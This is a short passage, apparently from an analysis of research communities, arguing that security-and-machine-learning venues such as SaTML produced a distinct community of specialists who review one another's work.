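The idea that a small group attended both kinds of meeting explains the organizers quite well but the reviewers and authors less well, because there are too many of them and most served on only one of the committees compared here. The venues seem to have produced a third community of specialists, drawn more from security than from machine learning, who know both literatures and review one another's work. Papernot similarly describes SaTML, in Wyllie, as the community's home. Most machine learning researchers have never had a reason to go to any of these meetings.
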